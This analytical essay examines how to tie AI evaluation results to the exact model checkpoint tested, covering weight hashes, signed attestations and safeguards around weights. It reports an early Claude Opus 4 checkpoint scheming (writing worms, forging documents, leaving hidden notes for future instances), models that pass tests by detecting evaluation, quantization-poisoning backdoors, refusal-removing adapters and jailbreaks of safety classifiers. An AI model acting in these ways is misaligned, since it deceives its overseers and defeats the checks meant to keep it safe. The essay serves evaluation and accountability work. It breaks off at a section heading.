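When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to argue that later training had changed the model a lot, whereas o1's developer had to argue that later training changed little. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, to examine an early checkpoint. Apollo put the model in situations where deception would help it achieve a goal, and found it trying to write self-propagating worms, forging legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked, and it did not consider the model capable of causing a catastrophe. But the model schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that checkpoint, publicly or internally.

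Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said that its own staff had seen much the same behavior. It said the results arose largely, though not entirely, because the early checkpoint was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset that dealt with such prompts, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, and it made several changes to the training. It acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models, based on similar situations in its own automated tests.

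This is the carry-over argument in reverse: A had a flaw, later training removed it, and so B does not have it. The burden of proof should be higher here than it was for o1, because Anthropic had direct evidence of a serious flaw in A and was relying on a fix. The obvious test was to rerun Apollo's evaluation on the released checkpoint.

A critic who had audited ordinary IT systems added that when an audit finds a problem, the usual practice is to fix it and audit that part again, partly because a glaring fault can hide others. Apollo may have spent its time on a model that misbehaved whenever a system prompt pushed it to, and had little chance to find subtler problems that would remain after the fix. However, Anthropic did not base its decision to release Opus 4 on Apollo's approval. One of its researchers explained that the company considered the model safe to release because it was not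 capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its inclinations, and that the behavioral tests were not meant to prove it safe.

Apollo also specified that its advice was against deploying the early checkpoint, and Anthropic reproduced that wording. A headline saying that Apollo had advised against releasing Claude Opus 4 would have been unfair to Anthropic, and one saying that Apollo had tested Claude Opus 4 before release would have reassured customers too much.

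### Why developers send early checkpoints

Outside testing takes time. METR had a week with an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the model's release in February 2025. More recently, it had 10 business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR then wrote up its findings, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. If a developer stopped all training before giving outsiders access, each release would wait several weeks unless the evaluators worked faster.

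Early access also allows findings to improve the model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported the missing refusals on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Had SecureBio first seen the model on the day of release, its finding would have described a weakness already in public use. (The production classifiers did block every request on this task throughout, so the missing refusals removed one layer of protection, not all of it.)

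These are good reasons to test early checkpoints, but the results may not apply to the released product. A developer can test early and still repeat the test before release. For Astra, SecureBio completed its whole engagement, including the second round, in the 22 days between first access and release. Repeats may be harder to arrange for evaluations that need long agent tasks or human volunteers.

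An evaluator's conclusion may also rest on results from several checkpoints. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. Each benchmark score also came from some checkpoint. An attestation that identifies only the checkpoint behind the evaluator's API connection would not tie most of this evidence to an identified checkpoint.

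### Mythos 5.2 and "Model 3 Early"

Developers often use placeholders to discuss a model before it has a public name, or to avoid revealing that it is about to become a product. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) refers to "Mythos 5 and Model 2". A reader can't tell from that label which product, if any, Model 2 became.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which referred to one checkpoint as "Model 3 Early". The public could not yet tell which model this was. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. On the same day, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 and explained that the checkpoint it had evaluated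 was "Model 3 Early" from the earlier report.

That sentence lets a reader combine two reports that would otherwise seem to concern different models. The word "Early" also suggests that a later version existed. METR dated its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, but worded its conclusions as claims about the product. It believed "Claude Mythos 5.2" was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results and, though uncertain, thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

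If later training made the model more capable, the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step forward would still hold, and might be an understatement, but the conclusion that it probably can't automate AI research would become less secure. A finding that a model can do something usually remains true after further training, so the carry-over argument is needed mainly for findings that it can't, which include most attestations about dangerous capabilities. METR directed readers to its 5 November assessment for a broader view because that work drew on much more internal information.

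A placeholder name can be a good identifier if the developer uses it for exactly one checkpoint and later publishes which product came from that checkpoint. If the developer never publishes this, the placeholder still protects its plans, but customers can't tell which product the finding applies to.

### Figures that changed on launch day

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra* and changed several of the post's figures within hours. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page for the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

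| Figure | First version | Changed to | When Forlini reported, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

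OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate for the models people could use. The explanation is reasonable, but a few points can matter a lot when the number is small. The change from 4.2% to 2% roughly halved Astra's reported rate of invented facts. OpenAI did not say which of the three possible causes applied to which figures, though it did say that the 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

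Not all the changes favoured OpenAI; the scores for two of Anthropic's models rose on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the checkpoint, settings, scaffold and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

A tested checkpoint can also be better than the released one. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. A similar dispute over benchmark scores for OpenAI's o3 also involved differences in computation. A developer has an incentive to report its strongest checkpoint for marketing and its weakest for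 a test of dangerous capabilities. It may publish both kinds of result under the same model name on the same day.

### How recent system cards identify checkpoints

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that evaluations come from the "final snapshots" unless a section specifies otherwise, and each section states which of the two configurations it covers. Readers of the o1 card in December 2024 had no such rule and had to guess. Anthropic's card also says that outside evaluators may receive different iterations of the model, for example with or without harmlessness training.

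However, "final" describes a checkpoint's place in the training process, so a later reader can't use it to identify the checkpoint. If Anthropic updated the model the following month under the same name, both checkpoints could be called final. The two names in OpenAI's later o1 text have a similar limit. The date in `o1-dec5-release` helps, but an outsider can't match either name to a file.

Dated lists of corrections are another improvement. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and two days later it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also changed the effort level it had reported as Fable 5's best on one benchmark from maximum to high. These were small clerical errors, but until the correction a reader would have attached the figures to the wrong configuration. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change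 log, listed first in its contents. Fortune had to use archived web pages to find out what OpenAI had changed in the Astra announcement. A change log makes that unnecessary if the developer records every revision.

### Choosing the checkpoint that passed

A developer can avoid all these problems by testing the exact checkpoint it releases, but one critic of the Claude Opus 4 card raised another that would remain. Developers run the same tests on many checkpoints during training and use the results to guide what they do next. If they continue until a checkpoint passes and then release that one, the released model is certain to have passed. Its pass is therefore weaker evidence than a pass from a model tested only once.

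Part of the problem is luck. Imagine that every checkpoint in a training run has the same hidden flaw, and that the test misses the flaw 5% of the time. One test on one checkpoint would give false reassurance in 1 case out of 20. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower. The effect would remain, and an attestation for the checkpoint that passed would not show it.

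Training towards the tests can do more damage than luck. The critic described two kinds of model that would pass without being safe. One has learned to behave well in the situations the tests contain but would misbehave in slightly different ones. The other behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not chosen Opus 4 this way. They said they had not trained hard against their own assessment, and that much of it consisted of people and programs searching for new ways to provoke bad behavior, which is harder to train against than a fixed list of questions. They also argued that testing many checkpoints helps because a model hiding bad intentions would probably have slipped at some point in its development, and tests of earlier checkpoints gave them a chance to see it. One of them accepted that the critic's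 concern would return in a different form if a company kept training until its best testers could no longer find a problem. They also acknowledged that they had not strictly held back any tests until the end.

The reply is fairly persuasive for Opus 4, mainly because Anthropic published so many unflattering results about it. It is less persuasive when a developer has published nothing but a one-sentence attestation.

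The same concern limits what a repeat test can show after a repair. OpenAI already knew that SecureBio had found a weakness on the screening task when its updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request there. The result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the behavior SecureBio reported, but weaker evidence about other dangerous requests that OpenAI had no particular reason to work on. An evaluator can reduce the problem by withholding some tasks from the developer and running them only on the checkpoint intended for release. If the model fails and the developer trains it again, those tasks have influenced the training too, so the evaluator will need new ones for the next checkpoint.

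## Weight hashes: what they fix and what they leave open

A checkpoint label such as `o1-dec5-release` means something only to people who can look it up in the developer's records. A weight hash is a label that anyone can compute from the artifact, the file or files that hold the weights. Two people who each have a copy can therefore find out whether their copies are identical without exchanging them. Hugging Face's *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors*, a page on a popular site for sharing models, describes a 4.86 GB file that holds part of a model called K2, and gives this hash for it:

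`e23d53ee9dac243cd891dd9fe5692fa87f443ec4ee68c90cbc64359a1311da14`

Anyone who downloads the file can run SHA-256 on it and should get the same 64 characters. If a single bit is wrong, the result will be an unrelated string.

### Why 64 characters can stand for terabytes

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits. There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash, but a cryptographic hash function makes such files practically impossible to find. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that it should be difficult to find two different inputs with the same hash (collision resistance) or an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance). A related property, second-preimage resistance, means that someone who has one file can't feasibly find a different file with the same hash.

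Suppose the attestation for Model K includes the hash of the tested weights. Second-preimage resistance prevents anyone from later building a different model with the same hash. But a dishonest developer could prepare a harmless model and a dangerous one before the test, adjusting both until their hashes matched. Only collision resistance prevents this, and an attestation needs it because the developer makes the files. Researchers have produced collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so evaluators should not rely on either.

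For practical purposes, two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical, because the best known way to find a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take roughly ten trillion years. Two files with different hashes differ somewhere, but comparing the hashes doesn't show whether the difference is a corrected typo or a completely new model.

### Hashing a model stored in many files

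Developers split large models into numbered files called shards. Hugging Face lists a copy of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.56 TB in 118 files. Of these, 96 are shards of the weights, most of them about 17 GB. One way to get a single hash for all 96 is as follows:

1. Fix the list of shards, their order and their file format.
2. Hash each shard separately, so that hᵢ = H(shard i).
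3. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then do the same with the results, until one hash is left. This is called the Merkle root.

For four shards, with ‖ meaning "joined to", the root is

R = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ).

Kimi K3's 96 shards would need seven rounds of pairing (96, 48, 24, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1), with a padding value added when the number is odd. Changing any shard, or swapping two different ones, changes the root. Proving that one shard belongs to the model requires only that shard and seven other hashes, which total 224 bytes, instead of the remaining 95 shards.

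A simpler design joins all the hashes in order and hashes the result once. The fine-tuning audit system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this with fixed-size chunks of data. For 96 shards, this works as well as the tree because the full list of hashes is only 3 KB. The tree is more useful when the pieces are small. Gan and Ghodsi hash models in blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would divide Kimi K3 into about 190 million blocks. The full list of hashes would be 6 GB, but a proof for one block would need only 28 hashes, or less than 1 KB.

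Hashing a model this large takes minutes. On Python's bug tracker, a programmer posting as oconnor663 (2022) reported that one thread of a laptop processor ran SHA-256 at 1,816 MB per second. At that speed, Kimi K3 would take

1.56 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.816 × 10⁹ bytes per second ≈ 859 seconds,

or about 14 minutes. A newer function, BLAKE3, ran at 8,754 MB per second on the same laptop and would need about 3 minutes. The advantage depends on the processor. eBASH's *Measurements of hash functions on one machine* (2026) puts SHA-256 at 2.05 processor cycles per byte and BLAKE3 at 1.72 on a 2023 Intel chip. At 3 billion cycles per second, that would be about 18 minutes against 15.

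Hashing several shards at once is faster still. Sixteen threads at the laptop's SHA-256 speed would finish in under a minute if storage could supply the data fast enough, but a drive that reads 7 GB per second would need almost 4 minutes to read it all. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reports signing a 14 GB model in 2.1 seconds. At that rate, Kimi K3 would also take about 4 minutes. Hashing time is therefore not a good reason to leave a hash out of an attestation.

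### What changes the hash, and what changes the behavior

Many changes produce a new hash without a meaningful change in behavior. A developer may save the same weights in another file format, or split them into 48 shards instead of 96. Joining the shard hashes in a different order also changes the final hash, even though every shard is the same. Converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones can preserve every value exactly while doubling the size of the files.

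The choice of files to hash also matters. Kimi K3's folder contains a README and a licence as well as weights, so a hash of the whole folder would change if someone corrected the README. But a hash of only the weights would miss changes to some small files that affect how the model runs. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows verification failing after `config.json` is deleted from a small, signed IBM model. That failure is useful because software normally needs the file to load the model correctly.

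Listing a hash for each file solves part of the problem, because a reader can then see whether the README or the weights differ. Gan and Ghodsi instead hash the weights in GPU memory, optionally with a separate hash for each layer. Such a hash should not depend on how the developer split the weights across files. Per-layer hashes can also show which layers changed, which helps when fine-tuning has modified only a few.

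Other changes affect a model's behavior without changing the hash of its base weights. One example is adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the serving software combines with the base model. In a common design, the software replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices stored in their own file. A developer could train an adapter that removes the model's refusals, and the hash of the base file would stay the same. If the developer instead merged the adapter into the base weights and saved the result, the new file would have a different hash, but the merged model would behave almost exactly like the base model with the adapter.

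Steering vectors, which software adds to a model's internal activity while it runs, also leave the base file unchanged, as do system prompts and filters. Default settings can matter too. According to zai-org's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the public record of an open-weight model, the template that prepares text for the model requests maximum reasoning effort unless the user selects low or high. An evaluator using maximum effort and a customer using low effort would be running identical weights, but the customer might see much weaker performance.

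### Compressed copies

A compressed model needs its own hash and a record of where it came from. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says that producers must create a new signature for every derived model, including fine-tuned and quantized ones. It uses the term "provenance claim" for a statement about how a model was made. For a compressed model, a complete claim would give the hashes of the source and the result, the conversion tool and its version, and the settings. If the tool always produces the same output from the same input, anyone with both models can repeat the conversion and check the claim.

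The page for *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (GrEarl, 2026), a compressed copy of Kimi K3, gives an important part of such a record, the commit hash of the exact revision of Moonshot's files that GrEarl used. The copy takes up 864.81 GiB in 94 parts, about 60% of the original's size.

The link shows where the copy came from, but someone still has to test how it behaves. GrEarl does not own enough hardware to run the full model and relies on results from independent users. Compression can lower a model's scores, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, and someone may also have tampered with the model. Sharif's draft proposal for signing AI models and their outputs lists "quantization poisoning" among its motivating threats. In this attack, someone prepares a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user compresses it. An evaluator who tested only the original would miss the problem,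 even with a perfect record of the conversion.

### Three claims that a hash can seem to make

If Model K's developer publishes a weight hash next to the evaluator's conclusion, a customer will probably assume that the evaluator tested those weights and that the product runs them. That assumption combines three claims:

1. This file has this hash.
2. This file is what the evaluator queried.
3. This file is what users reach.

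A published hash supports only the claim about the file, and only people who have the file can check it. The other two claims need separate evidence.

An evaluator who works through an API receives text and can't see which weights file produced it. If OpenAI had sent METR a hash along with access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could have repeated the hash in its statement but not confirmed it. To confirm it, an evaluator would have to hash the weights and run the tests on a machine it controls, or have some trustworthy way of observing the developer do both. Otherwise, the hashed file might not be the one the API ran during the tests.

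The claim about users is harder to support because it has to remain true after the test. Sharif's draft says no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the same code and weights during both evaluation and deployment in trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that can prove what they loaded.

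Gan and Ghodsi propose checking the hash whenever a model loads, which narrows the gap between the stored file and the running model. But their design assumes that whoever runs the check is honest. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether a criminal has tampered with its download, but less so for an attestation, where the developer whose statement needs checking usually runs the machines.

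An unverified hash is better than a name because it makes the developer's statement precise enough to be proved false. A developer that says it supplied the "final checkpoint" can later argue about what it meant by "final". If it gave a hash, an inspector with access to the archived weights and the server records could check the statement. The developer has to keep both, though. Once it deletes the weights, nobody can connect the hash to a model.

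### What a hash gives away

A plain hash doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody can recover a terabyte of numbers from 256 bits or guess the weights of an unreleased model. But it does allow comparisons that the developer may not want.

If two secret evaluations list the same hash, readers can tell that they cover the same model. That might reveal that a model a company tested in spring under a code name is the one it launched in autumn. Anyone who has the weights, such as an employee, a business partner or a thief, can also confirm a match. If the model is openly available, anyone can hash the public candidates until one matches. The risk is greater for small files, because if a developer published the plain hash of a small, secret settings file, an outsider might find its contents by trying every plausible combination. Kimi K3's `generation_config.json`, for example, is only 53 bytes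 long.

A salted commitment avoids these comparisons. The developer mixes the weight hash h with a long random number r, called a salt, and publishes only the result:

c = H(r ‖ h).

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer computes h from the tested weights and generates a new 256-bit r.
2. The evaluator checks h as far as its access allows, recomputes c from r and h, and keeps a sealed copy of both.
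3. The signed attestation includes c, while r and h stay secret.
4. If a regulator later needs to identify the model, the developer or evaluator gives it r and h. The regulator computes H(r ‖ h) and compares the result with c.
5. The regulator hashes the weights in question, or supervises while the developer does so, and compares the result with h.

Without r, an outsider who has the weights can't test whether they match c. With a different r for each report, two commitments to the same model look unrelated. The developer also can't later claim that c commits to a different model, because that would require a collision, meaning another pair of r and h that gives the same c. This holds only if r and h have fixed lengths. Otherwise, someone could get another pair by splitting the joined string in a different place.

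If the evaluator skips the second step, the commitment could contain anything, even the hash of an empty file, and nobody would notice until a regulator opened it. The sealed copy matters because, if only the developer held r, it could make the commitment useless by losing r.

Secrecy also causes problems for readers, who sometimes need to know that two reports concern the same model, as they did with "Model 3 Early" and Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer could use a commitment while a model is unannounced and publish r and h on the day of release. This would keep its plans private until then and let readers connect the reports afterwards.

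### Signing tools in 2026

A hash needs a digital signature to show who is vouching for it. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed hash.

The main standard made specifically for models is OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation) Model Signing, or OMS. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list once (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Signing the whole list prevents a problem that Red Hat describes: if each file had its own signature, a user could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid.

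OMS reuses existing formats for ordinary software. The list of files and hashes is an in-toto statement; in-toto is a framework for recording the steps in producing software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever a reader needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

Signers can use their own long-term keys or Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then records the event in a public log that nobody can edit, so a company can watch for signatures others have made in its name. A developer who doesn't want a public entry for an unannounced model can use ordinary keys or a private Sigstore installation.

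Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, is usable but still labeled "alpha". It can hash whole files or parts of files but not individual arrays of weights, so converting a model to another file format invalidates its signature. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

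The same formats could carry evaluation results. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and gives a benchmark score as an example. It adds that parties other than the model's producer can attach such claims as separate statements. An evaluator could therefore sign a statement that Model K, identified by its root hash, did not reach threshold T. OMS did not yet support its field for custom information when Maruseac and colleagues announced the standard. *Beyond Training* found that practice is even further behind.

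A valid signature doesn't make a statement true. In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, readers decide which signers to trust and can withdraw that trust from a signer who turns out to have made a false claim. An evaluator's signature on an attestation should cover only what the evaluator checked. If the hash came from the developer, the evaluator should say so in the attestation.

### Open-weight and closed models

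With an open-weight model, anyone can check the hash by downloading the files. An evaluator can also run the tests on its own machines and report exactly which files it used, which supports the claim about what it queried as well as the claim about the file. A customer who downloads the same files can then confirm that they match, but one who uses the model through a hosting company has no files to compare.

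The public record for GLM-5.3 includes a 40-character commit hash, which identifies one revision of the model's whole folder and would take one line to report. This hash also fixes the weights indirectly, because Hugging Face keeps large files outside Git and replaces each with a small pointer containing the real file's SHA-256 hash. However, Git's 40-character hashes come from SHA-1, so an evaluator worried about a dishonest developer should report the SHA-256 hashes too.

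No published evaluation of a frontier model, open or closed, appears to have given a weight hash. METR, SecureBio and OpenAI have identified the models they tested by product names, checkpoint labels and dates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, all of which are open-weight models. A hash would be most useful for models like these, because readers could check it themselves.

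Evaluators may test a model before its weights are public, in which case they may have to rely on the developer for a hash. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot had released on 16 July 2026 but whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. Because the weights were not yet public, any hash in the assessment would have had to come from Moonshot. The UK institute said it intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were public, on the same basis as other open-weight models. A hash in that second report would let anyone with a copy of the weights check whether it matches the one the institute tested.

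The public can't check a closed model's hash, so its usefulness depends on who computed it. Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed than those who use an API, because they could ask to watch the stored weights being hashed and the same files being loaded for the test. The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 might be able to arrange this. Their attestations could then include a hash they saw computed, or a salted commitment to it.

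## Safeguards around the model: on, off or partly on

Developers put safeguards around a model's weights and can switch them on for one customer and off for another without changing the weights file. Systems with very different risks can therefore have the same weight hash, so an evaluator who has watched the right weights load still does not know everything that determines what a user will get.

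### What sits outside the weights

Four kinds of safeguard work this way:

- Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests, answers or both, and flag those that look dangerous.
- Routing sends a flagged request to a different model, usually a weaker one.
- Account permissions exempt some customers from some of the classifiers.
- Monitoring means that staff or software review the traffic later, and may close an account.

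Refusal training is different because it changes the weights, and so the hash.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. A separate language model then reviews anything the probe flags and decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days for monitoring, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring doesn't change any single answer, so an ordinary capability test can't measure its effect.

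### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted partners and runs without some of these classifiers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answers it.

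The difference in risk is large. In one test, Anthropic asked models to turn one of a set of Firefox browser crashes into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts with safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic reported no cyber scores for Fable 5, arguing that the classifiers fire so consistently on these tasks that it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If that is right, Fable 5 succeeds about one time in eleven, while Mythos 5 with safeguards off has the same hash and succeeds almost nine times in ten.

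The evidence for the argument is good but incomplete. On ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. Fable, the stronger model, had therefore already worked on the problem, and Opus 4.8 might have built on that work after taking over. Anthropic also ran cyber tests with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and it made no progress. This suggests that the early turns were of little use, at least to users who do not try to evade the safeguards, since nobody in those tests did.

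The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not reliably show which safeguards are on. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders of critical software, get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's launch post also announced a program for biologists. In one place, the post describes the model they will get as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones, and in another it calls that model Mythos 5. A security engineer and a biologist could therefore both be using "Mythos 5" with nearly opposite safeguards.

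Anthropic has kept the arrangement. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, as two configurations of one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern in November. Three weight hashes could cover all six product names and a larger number of safeguard settings.

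### What Anthropic tested in each configuration

For each test of the June models, Anthropic chose between Mythos 5, to show what the weights can do, and Fable 5, to match what the public would experience. The system card says which one it used:

| Test | System tested |
|---|---|
| Cyber capability, by Anthropic | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
| Cyber capability, by the UK AI Security Institute | early checkpoints of Mythos 5 |
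| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Biological weapons | final Mythos 5 for some tests, an earlier helpful-only variant for others |
| Everyday harmful and harmless requests | both |
| Main behavioral audit (deception, misuse and similar) | Mythos 5, without the added safeguards |
| Smaller audit of misuse | Fable 5 with classifiers and fallback |

For everyday harmful requests, the added classifiers made almost no difference. Through the API, 97.09% of answers from Mythos 5 and 96.94% of answers from Fable 5 were harmless, a gap within the margin of error. Most of these requests presumably fell outside the few areas the new classifiers cover. With a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's chat website, Fable's figure rose to 98.51%. Anthropic calls the Fable results a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June, because it updates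 system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from the models.

The behavioral audit is harder to apply to Fable. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the two share an underlying model. That is fair for ordinary conversations, but the system card treats Fable's overall behavior as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. In the smaller audit, which tried to provoke misuse, more than half of Fable's conversations fell back to Opus, so much of the behavior in that audit came from a model with a different name and hash.

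The public bug bounty tested safeguards similar to Fable's on a different model, Opus 4.8. It received about 100,000 jailbreak attempts. Two succeeded on a single task, and none produced a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the blocked tasks. A private bounty on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic cautions that the two set-ups were not identical, since each model needs its own probe. An attestation about safeguards should therefore also identify the model weights they were tested with.

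The UK institute attacked the launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long task.

### Benchmark scores from two models

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the response depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The API returns a refusal with a reason by default, but the customer can choose to have another model answer. The same exam can therefore produce different scores through an app and the API.

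*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares how outside testers handled the flagged questions. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable ranked second by the first score and 94th by the other. The difference of 37.6 points must come from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so Opus supplied more than a third of the correct answers that Vals AI credited to "Fable 5".

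The choice made little difference to the score on Vals AI's overall index (75.14% against 74.92%), because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. The effect of rerouting therefore depends on the subject and is greatest in the sciences most relevant to dangerous capabilities.

A blended score can be separated into its parts only if the tester reports how many tasks changed hands. If f is the share of tasks that went to the second model, a the pass rate on the tasks the first model kept, and b the pass rate on the others, the overall score is

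S = (1 − f)a + f·b.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted (f ≈ 0.15), but the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35%. The two percentages may measure different things, since the switch could happen in the middle of a task. The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% also doesn't show how much better Fable is than Opus, because the classifiers determined which tasks were in each group.

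Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find the switched tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation. Under the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic would have held a copy of the foundation's private questions.

Anthropic's own comparison shows a milder version of the same effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus on Terminal-Bench and almost none of it on SWE-bench Pro.

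### A safeguard that users would not have seen

Evaluators can count refusals and fallbacks when the developer reports them, but one of Fable 5's safeguards at launch would have produced neither. According to the original system card wording, preserved in Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user or falling back to another model. It would do this "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

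Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling". The day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June, the system card described a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, and its changelog recorded the replacement.

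The hidden version would have been a serious problem for an attestation, because the answers could have got worse while the hash and the product name stayed the same. None of these methods has to change the weights file, since parameter-efficient fine-tuning can produce a separate adapter. An evaluator testing whether Fable could automate AI research could have mistaken the weaker answers for a lack of ability. The 0.03% figure is not reassuring here, because such an evaluator might send almost only requests of the affected kind.

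### Which test supports which claim

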